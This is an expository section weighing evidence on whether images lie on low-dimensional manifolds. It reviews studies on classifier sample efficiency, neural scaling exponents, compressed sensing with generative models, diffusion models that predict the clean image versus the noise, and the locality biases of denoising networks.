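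### Classifiers on images with a chosen number of factors

Pope and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, to tell basenjis from beagles. They used BigGAN to generate the dog images from codes with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free entries, and every image had 32 × 32 pixels. They trained the network until it classified all its training images correctly, then measured its error on 1,700 other images. The more free entries the codes had, the more training images the network needed to reach a given error.

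Freeing more entries raises the dimension, but it also makes images of the same breed differ more. With 16 free entries, the basenjis are all modest variations on one picture, and the beagles are modest variations on another. If each entry changes the image by a similar amount, two basenjis are nearly three times as far apart with 128 free entries as with 16, so the two breeds probably overlap more. A fairer test would widen the range of the 16 entries until the images were as spread out as they are with 128.

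Next, Pope and colleagues kept 128 entries free and varied the size of the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels, or from 768 values to 196,608. Size had little or no effect on the number of training images needed. This is good evidence that a large ambient dimension doesn't by itself make learning harder. But they resized the images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which enlarges a picture by copying its pixels, so the larger images contained no new detail. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra detail in a photograph from a sharper camera makes learning harder.

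They also added noise with 256 to 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the network mostly needed more images as the noise dimension rose. The paper describes the noise in one passage as replacing randomly chosen values, which would mean the noisiest images lost five sixths of their content. Another passage describes it as added along random directions, which would give it a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels in each direction. Either way, the noise hides the object as well as adding dimensions. Noise a hundred times weaker would have just as many dimensions but would hardly affect a classifier.

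For real images, Pope and colleagues trained on pairs of categories from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more training images, but some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their estimates suggested. They conclude that dimension is one of several factors that matter. The best published accuracies they list support this, since CIFAR-10's is higher than SVHN's (99.37% against 99.01%) despite its higher estimated dimension.

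One of the other factors is how similar two images can be and still belong to different categories. Konz and Mazurowski (2024) measure this by label sharpness, K, which for two categories is one divided by the smallest distance between images with different labels. In their theory, the error after training on n images is at most proportional to

$$K\,n^{-1/d}.$$

The largest training sets in their main experiments had 1,750 images. With that many images, increasing d from 10 to 40 raises this limit by a factor of only 1.75, while K was about 2.5 times as high for medical scans as for natural photographs. A small tumour can change a scan's correct label while changing few of its pixels. So for training sets like these, the labels could easily matter more than a fourfold difference in dimension.

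### What scaling exponents reveal

As a network grows, its loss often falls as a power law, N^(−α), where N is the number of adjustable weights. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the exponent α depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and with N weights a network can fit roughly N pieces independently. Each piece then covers a small cube with sides of length $s=N^{-1/d}$. Within the cube, the flat piece misses the curved function by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, which gives

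$$\text{loss}\propto N^{-4/d}.$$

Halving the loss then takes 2^(d/4) times as many weights, which is 4 times as many at d = 8 and about 1,700 times at d = 43. At d = 3,300, the average effective dimensionality of small colour photographs at a noise level of 8 grey levels, it is about 10^248 times. Since networks do improve as they grow, either far fewer dimensions of the images matter, or the function being learned is easier to approximate than an arbitrary smooth function of thousands of variables.

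Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula by training student networks of many sizes to imitate a teacher, a fixed random network with 2 to 19 inputs. The value of 4/α closely matched the dimension that TwoNN measured in the students' last hidden layer. The formula also did well on CIFAR-10, with small networks of about 5,000 to 70,000 weights. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the power laws themselves were less clear.

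Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to the number of training examples. They too found that 4/α matched the dimension in teacher-student experiments, but they described the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear". Changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponent, while merging categories into broader ones did not. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the images rather than the labels, though not necessarily on the images' dimension.

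Even a perfect match on photographs would not give the dimension of the photographs themselves. Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the network's last layer, after the network had discarded information irrelevant to the task, and they define the data manifold as a property of both the task and the dataset. The photographs could therefore have a much higher dimension than d.

The formula also gives only a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its number of variables suggests. An exponent of 0.5 therefore implies at least 8 dimensions but sets no upper limit. Sharma and Kaplan demonstrated the effect of structure with a teacher that added up three separate functions of three inputs each. The students' last layer had about nine dimensions, but their loss fell at the rate expected for three, presumably because they learned the three functions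 separately. If networks can handle a photograph's regions separately in the same way, its total dimension might have little effect on learning.

Loss can follow a power law even when the data don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Bahri and colleagues worked out that when a linear model learns from features whose variances fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, its loss falls with exponent α. The Gaussian data used in earlier sections have variances of 1/i², so α is 1. By the rule 4/α, they would have four dimensions, although they fill all 150,528.

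Two other papers weaken the link further. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), the same kind of scaling can occur when the data form disconnected clusters. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives a dimension of 2/α instead of 4/α, which halves every value, and treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Recovering an image from few measurements

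Compressed sensing reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than it has pixel values. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixel values, as in some medical scanners. Many images fit the same measurements, so the method needs an assumption about which images are plausible. Traditionally, it assumes that the image is sparse, meaning that most of its values are close to zero, perhaps after a change of coordinates. Lasso is a standard method for finding such an image.

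Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assumed instead that the image lies near the range of a generator G, the set of all images it can produce. Their method searches for the code z whose image G(z) best agrees with the measurements. They proved that this works with about

$$m\approx\kappa\log\frac{Lr}{\delta}$$

random measurements, up to a constant factor. Here κ is the code length, L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, r is the largest size of code allowed, and δ is a small tolerance.

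In the proof, about $(Lr/\delta)^{\kappa}$ small patches cover everything the generator can produce. Random measurements preserve the distances between M points if the number of measurements is proportional to log M, so two clearly different outputs give clearly different measurements. The number of pixel values doesn't appear in the formula for the number of measurements.

If x is the true image, the theorem limits the error of the reconstruction to

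$$6\min_z\|G(z)-x\|$$

plus terms for measurement noise, the tolerance δ and an imperfect search. The theorem would hold equally well for a generator trained on television static. It says nothing about how small the minimum is for photographs, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. Bora and colleagues ran these with images left out of training.

| | MNIST, VAE | CelebA, GAN |
|---|---|---|
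| Code length | 20 | 100 |
| Pixel values | 784 | 12,288 |
| Squared error per pixel from few measurements | 0.009 (100 measurements) | 0.028 (500 measurements) |
| Squared error per pixel with the whole image known | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Measurements before Lasso does better | more than 500 | more than 5,000 |

Bora and colleagues report that, overall, a generator needs 5 to 10 times fewer measurements than Lasso to reconstruct an image with the same accuracy. On MNIST, the VAE did as well with 25 measurements as Lasso did with 400. With 500 measurements of a face, the GAN produced a reasonable likeness, while Lasso's reconstruction was blurry.

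After 100 measurements of a digit, the VAE's reconstructions stopped improving, while Lasso's kept improving and eventually became better. To find out why, Bora and colleagues tried to reconstruct images that the generators had produced, and succeeded almost perfectly with few measurements. When they gave the method every pixel of a real image, most of the error remained. Real images evidently lie some distance outside the generator's range. Assuming the search found the closest code, the typical distance is about 18 grey levels per pixel value for both digits and faces.

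This is direct evidence that small photographs of faces lie close to a low-dimensional surface. A surface of at most 100 dimensions passes within about 18 grey levels of a typical photograph not used in training. The remaining difference could still vary in thousands of ways.

Later work lowered or removed the floor by letting the reconstruction leave the generator's original low-dimensional surface. *GenMod* (2022) describes a method that adds a sparse correction to the generator's output. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) discusses image-adaptive reconstruction, which adjusts the generator itself to fit the image being measured. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) mentions invertible networks, whose code is as long as the image. Such a network can produce every possible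 image, so the floor disappears, and reconstruction has to rely on some images being more probable than others.

Data can also be recovered from few measurements without lying on a low-dimensional surface. The Gaussian data with variances 1/i² vary in all 150,528 dimensions, but a method that knew those variances could use 100 random measurements to reconstruct all but about 1.5% of the total variance. Bora and colleagues show that generators describe digits and faces much better than sparsity does, but this doesn't establish that the images have exactly low dimension.

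### Predicting the image or the noise

A diffusion model's network can predict the clean image, the added noise, or the velocity, which is the difference between the two. Given the noisy input, any one of these determines the others, so a perfect network should do equally well with all three. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) found that the choice makes a very large difference in practice.

Their model is a transformer that cuts an image into 256 patches and represents each patch internally by 768 numbers. A patch has 48 values at 64 × 64 pixels and 768 at 256 × 256, so at the larger size the representation has no spare dimensions. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* repeated the comparison for a model that generates an image in a single step, using velocity averaged over the path from noise to image. The table gives FID scores (lower is better).

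| Model | Values per patch | Predicts clean image | Predicts noise | Predicts velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and He | 48 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| Li and He | 768 | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |
| Pixel mean flows | 48 | 3.80 | – | 3.82 |
| Pixel mean flows | 768 | 9.56 | – | 164.89 |

Li and He explain the contrast with the manifold hypothesis. They argue that clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, so a network of limited width can keep the information it needs, while noise varies in every direction and uses up all of its capacity. The pixel mean flows paper draws the same inference.

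Li and He support this with a test on data of known dimension. They placed two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained networks with 256-unit layers. Only the network that predicted clean data worked. With real images, they passed each 768-value patch through a linear bottleneck before the transformer. Bottlenecks of 32 to 512 values improved the generated images, and even a bottleneck of 16 values did not cause a collapse.

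The toy test shows that low dimension is enough to produce the contrast, not that the contrast requires it. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, derived it without assuming a manifold. Suppose a linear bottleneck keeps r of a patch's n directions. A network that predicts noise has to cancel the noise in the full input, but it can't see the noise in the n − r directions that the bottleneck removed. With noise of variance t, its estimate of the clean patch therefore has a squared error of at least

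$$t\,(n-r),$$

which grows without limit as the noise gets stronger. A network that predicts the clean patch can always fall back on the average patch, so its error never has to exceed the variance of the patches. The theorem requires only that this variance is finite.

With a bottleneck of 128 numbers and a noise variance of 361, the theorem's formula gives a minimum error of 300.833 per value. The noise-predicting network had an error of 300.836, while the image-predicting network's error was 0.110. Noise prediction had failed largely because the network was too narrow. When Kang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and widened the noise predictor from 768 to 896 numbers per patch, its FID fell from 404 to 93, and at 1,536 numbers it was 55.

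Television static satisfies the theorem's condition, so at high noise, predicting clean static through a bottleneck would also beat predicting the added noise by an ever-growing margin. The failure of noise prediction is therefore evidence about the added noise, and any evidence about photographs has to come from the success of image prediction.

That success fits the weaker reading, that clean patches are compressible. Most of the variation in a patch is in its overall colour and a few gradual changes of brightness, which a small number of linear coordinates can describe. Full-dimensional data would pass through a bottleneck just as well if its variance fell rapidly from one coordinate to the next. Even the narrowest bottleneck that Li and He tried keeps 16 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 4,096 for the whole image, so the experiment is compatible with images that vary in thousands of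 ways.

Li and He then increased the patch size to 3,072 and 12,288 values without widening the network, and the FID rose only from 4.37 to 4.64 and 4.82, respectively. But the standard FID calculation first shrinks images to 299 × 299 pixels, so fine detail missing from a 1,024 × 1,024 image would barely affect the score.

Kang and colleagues also measured the correction a good denoiser makes to simple linear denoising. At high noise, six of the 768 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in this correction. At low noise it took 416, although the correction was much smaller. A curved surface can extend in more straight directions than it has dimensions, so 416 is not an estimate of dimension. Still, the increase looks more like the gradual rise in effective dimensionality as noise falls than like a small, fixed dimension.

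A direct test of the two readings would use artificial images that have the same covariance as photographs but are otherwise random. If predicting the clean image still worked at 768 values per patch and predicting the noise still failed, explaining the contrast would not require a manifold. The theorem gives good reason to expect that result.

### Locality, scale and the bias of networks

The main rival explanation is that images have many dimensions but a structure that suits the networks, much of it local. A network can restore one pixel of a noisy photograph mostly from the pixels around it, and it can apply the same rule everywhere. A single 224 × 224 photograph therefore supplies about 50,000 overlapping examples. The near-independence of distant regions that Vandermeulen and colleagues described would help for the same reason.

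Processing an image at several scales can explain how a network places two eyes at the right distance on a face, which locality alone can't. At a coarse scale the whole face covers a few pixels, so even a small neighbourhood contains both eyes, and each finer scale only has to add detail. In *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues built a model of faces this way. It captured large structures with much smaller neighbourhoods than a model working directly on pixels needed.

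The same researchers examined what networks learn without such a design in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2024). They trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of face photographs, shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels. Networks trained on few images reproduced faces from their own sets. When each network had 100,000 training images, the two generated nearly the same new face from the same starting noise.

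A low dimension alone would not explain this agreement. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for CelebA is 26 dimensions. If 100,000 points are spread evenly through a 26-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically 64% of the radius away. A method that only assumed smoothness between neighbouring images would therefore have almost no close neighbours to learn from. The networks must share a strong bias towards certain solutions, and the quality of the generated faces suggests that this bias suits photographs.

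Kadkhodaie and colleagues identified such a bias by examining how the denoisers treat individual images. A trained denoiser in effect breaks a noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow that image's contours and smooth regions, and suppresses the weak ones. They then tested whether the networks would stop using these patterns when something else worked better.

One test used images known to be low-dimensional. Each showed a disc on a plain background, and only five factors varied: the disc's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep only the noise along the five corresponding directions, for a squared error of about 5t. A network trained on 100,000 of these images did not fully exploit their low dimension. It kept additional wave-like patterns around the disc's contour and across the background,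 which raised its error above the optimum.

Another test used images made of smooth regions with smooth contours, for which mathematicians know the best achievable denoising. Here the networks were close to optimal. These images have no fixed low dimension. Suppose M well-chosen patterns can describe such an image with a squared error proportional to $M^{-a}$, where a is larger for smoother images. Keeping M patterns also keeps noise of about tM, and the total error is lowest when

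$$M\propto t^{-1/(a+1)}.$$

The number of patterns worth keeping therefore grows without limit as the noise falls. For a = 1, it grows tenfold each time t falls a hundredfold, as in the Gaussian data.

The researchers also shuffled the pixels of every face photograph in the same way. Shuffling preserves the distance between any two images, so the shuffled faces have the same intrinsic dimension as the originals, and the best possible denoiser does equally well on both. The trained networks did substantially worse on the shuffled faces. The networks depend on neighbouring pixels being related, which intrinsic dimension does not measure.
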